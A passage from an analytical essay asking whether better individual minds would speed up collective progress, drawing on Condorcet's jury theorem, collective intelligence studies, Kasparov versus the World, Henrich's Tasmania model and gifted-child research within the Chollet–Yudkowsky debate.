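One can accept all this and still say that a team only resembles a thinker, because every act of seeing, remembering and deciding on the bridge happens in some sailor's head, and the team has no belief about the ship's position beyond what the sailors themselves believe. The philosopher Ronald Giere took roughly this view in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007). He accepted that people and instruments can together form a cognitive system but thought that only the people know anything.

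When the ship *Palau* lost its gyrocompass on the way into harbour, the team had to work out each true bearing by adding up several numbers. After much confusion, the crew settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that parts of this arrangement came about without reflection, as each person adapted to the demands of their own task. He concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

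The case shows that a group can arrive at a good method nobody had thought of, but it is less clear whether this makes the group a thinker. People who each take the easiest route across a lawn similarly wear a good path into the grass, and nobody says the crowd thought of the path.

Hutchins's considered position is more modest than the phrase "discovered by the organization" suggests. In his 2007 paper, he says that the boundary of a cognitive system should depend on what one wants to explain, and that for some purposes a person's skin or skull is the right place to draw it. Some of his admirers go further. The sociologist Bruno Latour, reviewing the book, took its central finding to be that cognition "has nothing to do with minds nor with individuals".

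The answer could matter a lot for some moral questions. If a company or a court really has beliefs and intentions, it makes more sense to blame it, and not just its employees, for what it does. If it also had experiences, people could wrong it. But, as with Otto's notebook, the answer doesn't help with forecasts. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* treats distributed cognition and similar views as guides to where researchers should look, and as too abstract to predict, say, what a faculty meeting will decide. Predicting that requires a model of how the group combines its members' efforts.

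### What better voters add

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the simplest such model in 1785. Each voter chooses between two answers, one of them right, and the majority decides. In the standard version, all voters are equally likely to be right, and they are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

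If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, an average of 55.55 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong when 50 or fewer are right, which is about one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the average rises to 60.6, the cutoff is about two standard deviations below it, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. Raising each voter's accuracy by 5 percentage points therefore raises the majority's by about 14.

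If voters are each right 55% of the time and vote independently, it takes about 417 of them for the majority to be right 98% of the time. When individual accuracy is near 50%, doubling each voter's edge over a coin toss from 5 points to 10 improves the majority's accuracy about as much as quadrupling the number of voters.

The advantage of better voters disappears once the group is big enough. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If civilization worked like this, with huge numbers of people making independent judgements, Chollet would be right that better brains add almost nothing.

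But people's mistakes are rarely independent, because people read the same newspapers, went to the same schools and listen to each other. Suppose that on half of all questions, every voter follows the same article, which is right as often as a single voter would be. On the other half, they judge independently.

| Group | Each voter right 55% of the time | Each voter right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
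| 101 voters, all independent | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 voters, all independent | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 101 voters, shared article on half the questions | 70% | 79% |
| 1,001 voters, shared article on half the questions | 77% | 80% |

With the shared article, the majority at 55% can never be right more than 77.5% of the time, even with a billion voters, because adding people doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Only a better article, or voters who stop relying on it, can raise that limit. So whether better minds help a large group depends on whether they would recognize errors that everybody now shares. The model doesn't show whether they would, and very able people who all learned from the same textbook may still make the same mistake.

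Communication can create shared errors as well as correct them. Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells) that exchanged messages while interpreting a situation. He concluded that more communication is not always better, because networks that influenced each other strongly from the start tended to settle on one interpretation before using much of the evidence.

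A vote also chooses only among answers that somebody has already proposed. Population size may matter more for coming up with new answers, which depends on how people learn from each other.

### Whether groups have an IQ of their own

Psychologists have tried to measure directly how much members' ability matters to a group's performance. Individuals who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize as a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups.

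Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of the two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, which is similar to what psychologists find for individuals. They called this factor collective intelligence. It also predicted how well a group later did on a harder task, such as playing checkers against a computer.

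A group's collective intelligence had surprisingly little to do with its members' own intelligence. Its correlation was only 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with members' average ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes was 0.26. It also tended to be lower when a few people did most of the talking, and its correlation with how unevenly people took turns was −0.41.

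Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported nearly the opposite in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). Across three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores, a correlation of about 0.9. Woolley and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 for average intelligence corresponds to about 2%. Bates and Gupta found no evidence that groups do better when they take turns more evenly or include more women. In a statistical model that separated a group's underlying ability from chance variation on particular tests, members' IQ accounted for all of the underlying ability.

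The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), favours the original finding. Christoph Riedl, Young Ji Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't a fully independent check, but it covered about seventeen times as many people as Bates and Gupta's studies. The two influences are still hard to separate, because able people may also be better at dividing up a task and noticing who is good at what.

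Individual minds could matter a lot despite a low correlation, because group averages vary less than individual scores. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points and people join groups of four at random, the standard deviation of the groups' averages is only 7.5 points, which makes the effect of ability harder to detect. (The same problem applied to Bates and Gupta, so it can't by itself explain why the studies disagree.) The tasks also took strangers a few hours at most and needed no specialist training. The results are good evidence that teams of ordinary people can gain a lot by working together better, but poor evidence about what much more capable members would do on a research problem.

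### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anybody who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move. They could read recommendations from four young experts and argue on public message boards, which Kasparov could also read. After four months and 62 moves, the World team resigned.

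In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that groups combine their members' brainpower inefficiently. He argues that one brain beat thousands of times as much brain matter, so a machine wouldn't need a thousand times a brain's processing power to outdo a thousand people. He thinks this is probably because speech connects brains so slowly, and says that even somebody "a little more talented and practiced" than the members of such a group can beat it.

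Kasparov was far stronger than the typical voter. His rating that summer was 2851. A decent club player might be rated 1600, and the standard rating formula predicts that such a player would score about one point in every 1,300 games against him, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Yet Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Voting and discussion had made a group of mostly weak players strong enough to challenge the best player in the world.

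Most of the World's thinking was probably also done by a small group of serious analysts rather than by all 50,000 people. One of the four experts, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, worked with strong players on the message boards and combined their analysis, and the voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. Late in the game, her advice for one move wasn't posted in time, and the voters chose a move that lost quickly.

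Part of Yudkowsky's inference holds. The 50,000th voter plainly didn't add a whole person's chess ability to the World team, and Kasparov's win is a fair example of quality beating quantity. But it was one game, Kasparov moved first, and nobody replayed it with the World organized differently. We therefore can't tell from it whether the World lost because of slow communication, bad voting rules or the limits of its best analysts.

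Chess is also unusually hard for groups. Players can divide up the analysis, but they have to agree on one move, and mixing two plans is worse than following either one. The work of fixing a ship's position is much easier to divide, and a team can do in three minutes what may be too much for any one member. Making a microprocessor from raw materials divides so well, and needs so many kinds of expertise, that 50,000 engineers would have a far larger advantage over the best of them working alone than Kasparov has over an amateur.

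Yudkowsky expects machines to have faster links between minds. These would help a group most when its members know different things and can't easily tell each other. If the members already share a mistaken idea, as those in Hutchins's networks soon did, faster links might only help them agree on it sooner.

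## How knowledge builds up across generations

Weavers in Tonga once used a technique that impressed Captain Cook's expedition, but they lost it after European contact. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) reports that women there have been relearning it, starting from a tattered old museum specimen. They were presumably as intelligent as the weavers before them, but had nobody left to teach them the technique.

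Weaving of this kind is an example of cumulative culture, knowledge built up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. *Eureka!*, an article about innovation, compares the process to a ratchet, since people improve on what their predecessors left them and don't have to start again. Chollet's self-improving civilization gets most of its improvements this way. Whether better minds would change this process depends on how much of it comes from the number of people, the connections between them, and what each person can learn.

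### The collective brain

Some researchers think of a population whose members learn from one another as a collective brain that produces innovations. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich set out this idea in 2016. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues write in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) that an innovation no more requires a specific innovator than a thought requires a specific neuron. They think new ideas come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of what people already know.

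The Khanty, who hunt and fish in Siberia, found that snowmobiles put more strain on their sledges than the traditional design could take. One Khanty person borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and the hybrid began to spread between communities. Somebody had to think of combining the designs, but a person who had never seen a Russian sledge would have had much less to work with.

A bigger, better-connected population gives each learner more people to copy and more ideas to combine. But it is also harder to coordinate, and people who are all in touch with each other tend to conform. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that was gaining popularity among professional Go players and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized it, and professionals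 soon stopped playing it. He may well have been right, but professionals were no longer playing the games that could have shown whether he was wrong.

Printing and schools let people pass on knowledge with fewer errors, and in the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, learning from others evolved under a wide range of conditions only when copying was very accurate. But more accurate copying also has drawbacks. It makes people more alike, and learning a large body of knowledge properly takes years. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite the observation that students typically learn no mathematics developed after 1900 unless they take a PhD.

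Because each person can learn only so much, people can specialize in different things. A small town may have one doctor who treats everything, while a doctor in New York can specialize in one part of the kidney. Somebody who spreads a fixed capacity for learning over ten subjects gets a tenth as far in each, but ten narrow specialists have trouble understanding each other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this the paradox of diversity, because differences between people give them more ideas to combine but also make those ideas harder to combine. A larger population can support more specialists. So could a population of better learners, since people who could learn twice as much could each cover twice as many subjects in the same depth and have more in common with their colleagues.

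### Copying the most skilled person

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the best-known mathematical model of how population size affects what a society knows. Suppose N people make fishing nets, and each has a skill score.

1. Scores vary. Most people are near a typical score, with a long tail of unusually good net-makers. Henrich uses a curve called the Gumbel distribution, whose spread is b. On this curve, the best of N people is expected to be b × ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
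2. Everybody in the next generation tries to copy that best person.
3. They usually fall short. The most common result is a points below the best person. Results vary with the same spread b, and the long tail of lucky or inventive learners pulls the average up slightly, so the average shortfall is a − 0.577b. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the curve.)
4. The new average is therefore higher than the old one by b × ln N, the best person's lead, minus a − 0.577b, the average loss in copying.

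This gives:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill rises only if the best person is far enough ahead to make up for the skill lost in copying. The smallest population that can keep the skill is the one at which the change in skill is zero, which is e raised to the power (a/b − 0.577).

| Usual shortfall (a) | Spread (b) | Threshold population |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 616 |
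| 7 | 1.1 | 326 |
| 6 | 1 | 227 |

A population of 500 gradually loses the skill under the first set of values and improves at it under either of the others. Making learners' results 10% more varied nearly halves the number of people needed to maintain the skill. Reducing the usual shortfall from seven points to six cuts that number by almost two-thirds.

Population has a weaker effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. With b at 1, doubling the population adds 0.69 points per generation, whether it grows from 500 to 1,000 or from one billion to two. A society of a billion would gain as much from cutting learners' usual shortfall by a tenth, from 7 to about 6.3, as from adding another billion people.

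This doesn't quite mean that cleverer people are worth more than extra people, because a and b don't measure intelligence. They depend on both the skill and the learner. A change that improves one of these values can also worsen the other. If everyone copied perfectly, both a and b would be zero and skill would never change. If better learners lost only 6 points but their results varied by only 0.8, because they all made similar guesses, the threshold would rise from 616 to about 1,015.

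When learners lose so little skill in copying that a is below 0.577b, skill rises even along a line of single learners, each taught only by the one before. Henrich accepts that this may happen with simple skills. He thinks it is rare for things like canoes and blowguns, because people make the obvious improvements within a few generations and the remaining ones are hard to work out.

Taken literally, the formula has skill rising by the same amount every generation forever. This is the linear progress Chollet describes, and a smaller shortfall would make it permanently faster. A more realistic assumption is that advanced techniques are harder to copy, so the shortfall, a, grows with skill. Progress then slows and eventually stops, but at a higher level for better learners. The model can produce either pattern, depending on how quickly copying gets harder as skill rises.

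### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

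At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

Henrich argues that isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from each other. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and leaves out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise a given craft, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners. Suppose that a, the average amount of skill lost in copying, is 8 for a hard skill and 6 for an easier one, and that b, the variation between learners, is 1 for both. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the hard skill goes from gaining 0.9 points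 a generation to losing 0.5, while the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better over the same period. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and he rejects an earlier archaeologist's idea of a "slow strangulation of the mind".

Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, to argue that the missing tools would have been useful in Tasmania. The Fuegians lived in a colder place on a similar diet of seals, birds and shellfish, and they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

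Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the idea that Tasmanians lost technology because fewer people were learning the skills. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, which were harder to make. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, these harder crafts should have disappeared first.

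The two sides disagree even about the boats, which Henrich describes as crude canoe-rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them, and Vaesen and colleagues describe as seaworthy bark canoes. The fish evidence is also in doubt, since Henrich mentions a suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. He acknowledges that Tasmanians may never have had some of the other missing tools. In their reply to Vaesen, Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. That seems right, and people who cite Tasmania as proof of the theory are relying on one of its weaker pieces of evidence.

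### Whom people learn from

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everybody copies the best person. Studies of small societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or whatever is most common, larger populations are no more skilled.

Henrich's paper had already covered the case in which people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise. His formula then gives slower change in either direction but the same threshold. The threshold stays the same only if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, roughly only the people who copy the expert count towards N. The correction is modest, since a population in which half do so would need about 1,200 people instead of 616.

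People seem to learn from both their parents and others. Henrich and colleagues argue that they learn first from their families and later from anyone noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa said they had learned most skills from their parents, but young men learned to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. Another study in the Congo Basin found that adults had first learned food taboos from their parents, but their taboos no longer matched their parents'. People's own accounts of who taught them therefore probably exaggerate the role of parents.

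Vaesen's earlier work was more favorable to the model than the 2016 critique. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, concluded that Henrich's model largely holds under more cautious assumptions, though a well-known later version by other researchers does not. The definition of complexity also matters. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population mattered much less when they defined a complex technology as one whose parts depend heavily on each other.

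### Counting tools

If the theory is right, larger societies should usually have more tools or more elaborate ones. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), using fishing and shellfish-gathering tools from ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship looks more like a logarithm than a straight line, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five to six times as many kinds of tool.

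*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same tendency among 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard nevertheless later co-wrote the critique with Vaesen. It counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside some other explanation, and only these two supported population size. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later conclusion by Collard and others that more than two-thirds of tests do not support the population hypothesis. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that critics have also pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies.

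Henrich and colleagues reply that the count of eight includes the same or very similar data three times, as well as one study that tested nothing. They mainly object that a census counts the wrong people, because the theory is about everybody who shares techniques, and hunter-gatherers learn from neighbouring groups over a wide area. In Texas, for instance, people got the bow and arrow from outside, after it had spread across North America over several thousand years.

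The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can explain away almost any negative result by citing unmeasured contact between groups. The positive results are also not decisive, because larger societies have more specialists, who get better through practice, and this could produce more complex tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect. The toolkit studies give decent evidence that population matters among farmers, but little evidence that it does among hunter-gatherers.

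### Experiments with groups

In a laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people how to make two virtual tools, a simple arrowhead that earned little and a complex fishing net that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. This resembles what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania, but it happened within one session.

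Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran chains of ten generations, in which each person could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. In a difficult image-editing task, people with five teachers improved steadily, while people with one did not improve. In a second experiment, which began with people trained as experts in tying knots, skill declined faster with one teacher than with five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

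Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no advantage for larger groups when people made paper aeroplanes. Henrich and colleagues think this task was probably too easy. Their model predicts that group size matters little for skills people can work out alone, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Beheim mentions other cases that don't fit a simple rule, including musical traditions, which do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations.

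More connection can also make a group worse. In an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), players mixed six starting ingredients into increasingly powerful potions. The best potion required combining the final products of two separate lines of discovery. In some groups, players saw everyone's results after every round, while in others they worked in pairs and changed partners every few rounds. Only groups that worked in pairs found the best potion. Players who saw everyone's results tended to follow whichever line produced good results first, like Hutchins's simulated networks when they settled on one interpretation too soon.

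Go may show something similar over a much longer period. Beheim analysed about 118,000 professional games played since 1600 and found that the variety of openings rose with the number of players up to a point, then fell. The recent fall came as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. This is a correlation found in Go alone, and less variety might mean that players have found the best openings.

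### How much extra people add

Other models of innovation give quite different results from Henrich's logarithm. Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated the potion game with groups of different sizes. Large and small groups needed about the same total number of attempts to find the best potion. A group ten times as large therefore finished in roughly a tenth of the time, so speed rose in proportion to population.

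Population size matters even more in the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017). A single population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, but the same people split into two isolated groups had only about 8,000. A larger population invents more basic tools and forgets fewer of them. Every basic tool can be combined with every other, so ten tools make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190. Creanza and colleagues assumed for this illustration that every combination is useful, which is certainly too generous.

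When migration between the two groups was rare, a migrant set off a burst of new combinations, after which the number of tools gradually fell back to its old level. Frequent migration kept the number permanently higher. If some inventions also let the population grow, the number of tools could keep rising rapidly without levelling off. Economists' growth models also include this feedback between invention and population.

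These models give different results because they describe different kinds of work. In Henrich's model, only the best person's skill gets passed on, so most extra people contribute nothing in any given generation. In the potion game, everybody's attempts count, as they might when chemists test thousands of compounds. Extra people add most when their discoveries can be combined, provided somebody can recognize which combinations are worth making.

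### Whether the population replaces the genius

There is fairly good evidence that innovation doesn't usually depend on one particular person. Skills can decline when learners have too few people to copy, and groups of ordinary people can build up techniques that none of them would have worked out alone. The comparison with neurons fits this, because a thought can survive the loss of almost any single neuron. But a brain full of faulty neurons thinks badly, so the comparison doesn't imply that the quality of individual minds is unimportant.

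The players in Moser and Smaldino's simulation all had the same abilities, yet some ended up with much better potions than others, and the best performers tended to be near the centre of the network. The researchers call these "genius effects". Networks that innovated faster also had more unequal results. A historian looking only at who made the discoveries would probably have credited talent rather than position. But because the players were identical, the simulation can't show how much a more talented one would have added.

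Henrich's model gives exceptional people a central role. Every generation learns from its most skilled member, and a large population does better because it is likely to contain somebody further above the average. Progress depends heavily on how skilled that person is and how much of their skill others can pick up, regardless of who they are. If the usual shortfall fell from 7 to 3, with b still at 1, twelve people could keep improving a skill that had previously needed 616.

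Nobody has observed learners who differ from ordinary people by nearly that much. Henrich deliberately holds mental ability constant, and the experiments assign similar people to larger or smaller groups. These studies vary the number of people and the connections between them, which is partly why they find that those factors matter.

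## What differences between individual minds have done so far

Chollet argued in 2017 that the surroundings of exceptionally intelligent people limit what they achieve. If the brain determined how well a person solves problems, he reasoned, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems others thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they do neither. For the same reason, he thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, put into a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

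Chollet points out that the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, a score many undistinguished scientists share. The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees that people who changed history usually had more than intelligence helping them. He mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in obscure clerical jobs. But Boaz also thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

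Chollet complains that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring "proportionally exceptional power", but it is hard to say what would be proportional because IQ scores are ranks placed on a bell curve. A score of 160 means that about one person in 30,000 does as well, not that the person has 1.6 times as much of anything as the average person. It is easier to answer whether people at the very top of the range achieve more than people slightly below them.

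Yudkowsky gave two replies in the exchange that MIRI published. The first is that people occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it could not have contained complicated new machinery. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore evolve only when nearly everybody already has most of the parts. This seems right about new machinery, but it doesn't show how much difference it makes when the same machinery works slightly better. People's legs all have the same parts, yet some people run faster than others. Still, we can't infer what very different minds could do from the differences among people, just as we can't infer a motorcycle's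 top speed from the records of human sprinters.

He also replies that Chollet's argument would rule out things humans have already done. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so by the same reasoning no human should be able to walk on the Moon.

Chollet could answer that civilization built the rockets, and that a human alone in the jungle wouldn't build any either. To separate the effects of the brain from those of the surroundings, somebody would have to give a chimpanzee a human upbringing. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried this in 1931, when they raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases but never said a word, so a chimpanzee achieves little even with access to civilization.

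### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues looked for the origin of this difference by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but hadn't yet learned to read or do arithmetic. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

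On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes 33% to 36%. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%, and chimpanzees did better than the children at using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, after watching someone open a plastic tube to get a treat, apes tried to bite or break the tube, while toddlers copied what they had seen. Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) describe a similar difference, with chimpanzees attending more to results and children more to the actions that produce them.

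Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that children start with a special talent for learning from other people, and that this talent later gives them most of the other abilities apes lack. Tomasello (2007), summarizing an idea of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, wrote that what makes human thinking different "is not more individual brainpower". If so, Chollet could accept the comparison with chimpanzees as support for his view, because the apes lack access to the collective system.

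There are several reasons to be careful with the result. The primatologist Frans de Waal told the Los Angeles Times that the children, unlike the apes, were tested by members of their own species, which might matter on social tasks. The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, close to adulthood. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes were about equal on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had not improved. The tie Herrmann and her colleagues found may therefore have been a brief stage in children's development.

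Children could pull ahead of apes because their brains are still growing or because they have had two more years of learning from adults. Moll (2017) argues that the physical and social skills can't be separated like this, because children learn from other people what objects are for and how to use them. The tests may also be too crude to detect differences between chimpanzees and children, since they don't clearly separate apes from some other animals. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. The title of *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* indicates that ravens did too.

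Better social learning may also lead to better individual thinking. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared zoo orangutans from two species, the Sumatran, which is sociable in the wild, and the more solitary Bornean. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers think that species with more chances to learn from others evolve brains that are also better at working things out alone. They studied only one pair of species, but if they are right, it is a mistake to contrast social learning with brainpower.

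### How better learners could start a culture

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes', but the difference may have started small. According to the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated how this could have happened.

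1. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. They have small brains and no knowledge, and learn only by themselves.
2. Offspring inherit their parent's brain size and tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. They can also inherit a tendency to learn from adults other than their parent, and skill in choosing the most knowledgeable ones.
3. A bigger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of death, and the cost grows faster than the brain does. Knowledge lowers the risk again and lets the group support more members.
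4. The survivors reproduce, and the process repeats for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years of human evolution.

In most runs, the animals went on learning mainly by themselves. In a few, increases in brain size and group size reinforced each other. Bigger brains held more knowledge, which supported bigger groups, and bigger groups offered more to learn, which made still bigger brains useful. A population counted as having cumulative culture if an average member had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's typical knowledge alone.

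Copying accuracy mattered most. In populations that already learned from each other, culture began to accumulate under many conditions once learners typically acquired more than about 85% of what their teacher knew. Populations that began as individual learners needed almost perfect copying, though the researchers say their assumptions may exaggerate this. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at solving problems alone, or there would have been nothing worth copying. And knowledge had to be useful enough in their environment to make up for the demands of a big brain.

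Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, got a similar runaway process from a model built differently, in which groups compete for food and members compete for shares of it. They found that brains grew more when learners could pick up complicated skills as easily as simple ones, which is roughly what language makes possible. They also describe an earlier simulation in which a population stayed in a "dormant phase" for a long time before a "cognitive explosion". (This sort of explosion is slow. Our ancestors' brains took about two million years to triple in size.)

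A modest improvement in how individuals learn from each other could plausibly have started cumulative culture, but only in a species already close to the threshold. The models show only that this was possible, because the researchers built them to explain a known outcome, and Muthukrishna and his colleagues set the accuracy of copying by hand instead of letting it evolve.

If something like this did happen, better learners turned a species whose technology hardly accumulated into one whose technology kept growing. That is a counterexample to the claim that better parts leave the system unchanged. It is also a bigger change than a faster rate of growth, and groups of chimpanzees would not have made it however long they had.

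Yudkowsky also notes that evolution kept favouring larger human brains even though they use a lot of energy, and infers that each addition brought a larger benefit than the last. But in the simulations, the benefit of a bigger brain grows partly because there is more culture to learn, so we can't credit it all to the brain. Evolution also selects for surviving children, which is a poor measure of invention.

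Chollet could argue that humans had to cross the threshold only once. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and went from stone tools to microprocessors with about the same brain. This suggests that culture drove most of the progress after that crossing, but since brains barely changed, we again can't tell from this record what better ones would have done.

### Gifted children

Comparisons among people alive at the same time hold much more constant, since they can use the same libraries and laboratories. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian schoolchildren, most with IQs of at least 135, and followed them through life. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, did.

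The group in this story was too small to show that IQ doesn't matter for great achievement, although people often tell the story as proof that it doesn't. If one child in a million wins a science Nobel and a very high IQ makes winning a hundred times more likely, the expected number of winners among 1,500 children with very high IQs is 0.15. The most likely result is therefore no winners, even if IQ matters this much.

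The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971, gave children of about twelve or thirteen a harder test, the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam). David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) reported on 1,650 of them, all in the top 1% of ability, about four decades later. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. These figures are far above what one would expect from a random group. But about 96% did not have such tenure, so Chollet is right that most very gifted people don't do anything historic.

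In his 2017 essay he also claimed that there was no evidence of greater impact at an IQ of 170 than at 130. The children in this study allow a fairly direct check, since an IQ of 130 is roughly the top 2%, and their later careers suggest that the benefits of ability continue above that level. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 children from the top 1% for more than 25 years. Even among those with the same highest degree, the ones with better childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. In another group of 320, who were about one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal ability, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2% of American adults.

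Part of this may come from opportunity, since a twelve-year-old with an extraordinary score is invited to special courses and gets more attention from parents and teachers. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé dealt with this problem better in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), because everyone they studied had already been picked out as exceptional. They traced about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each.

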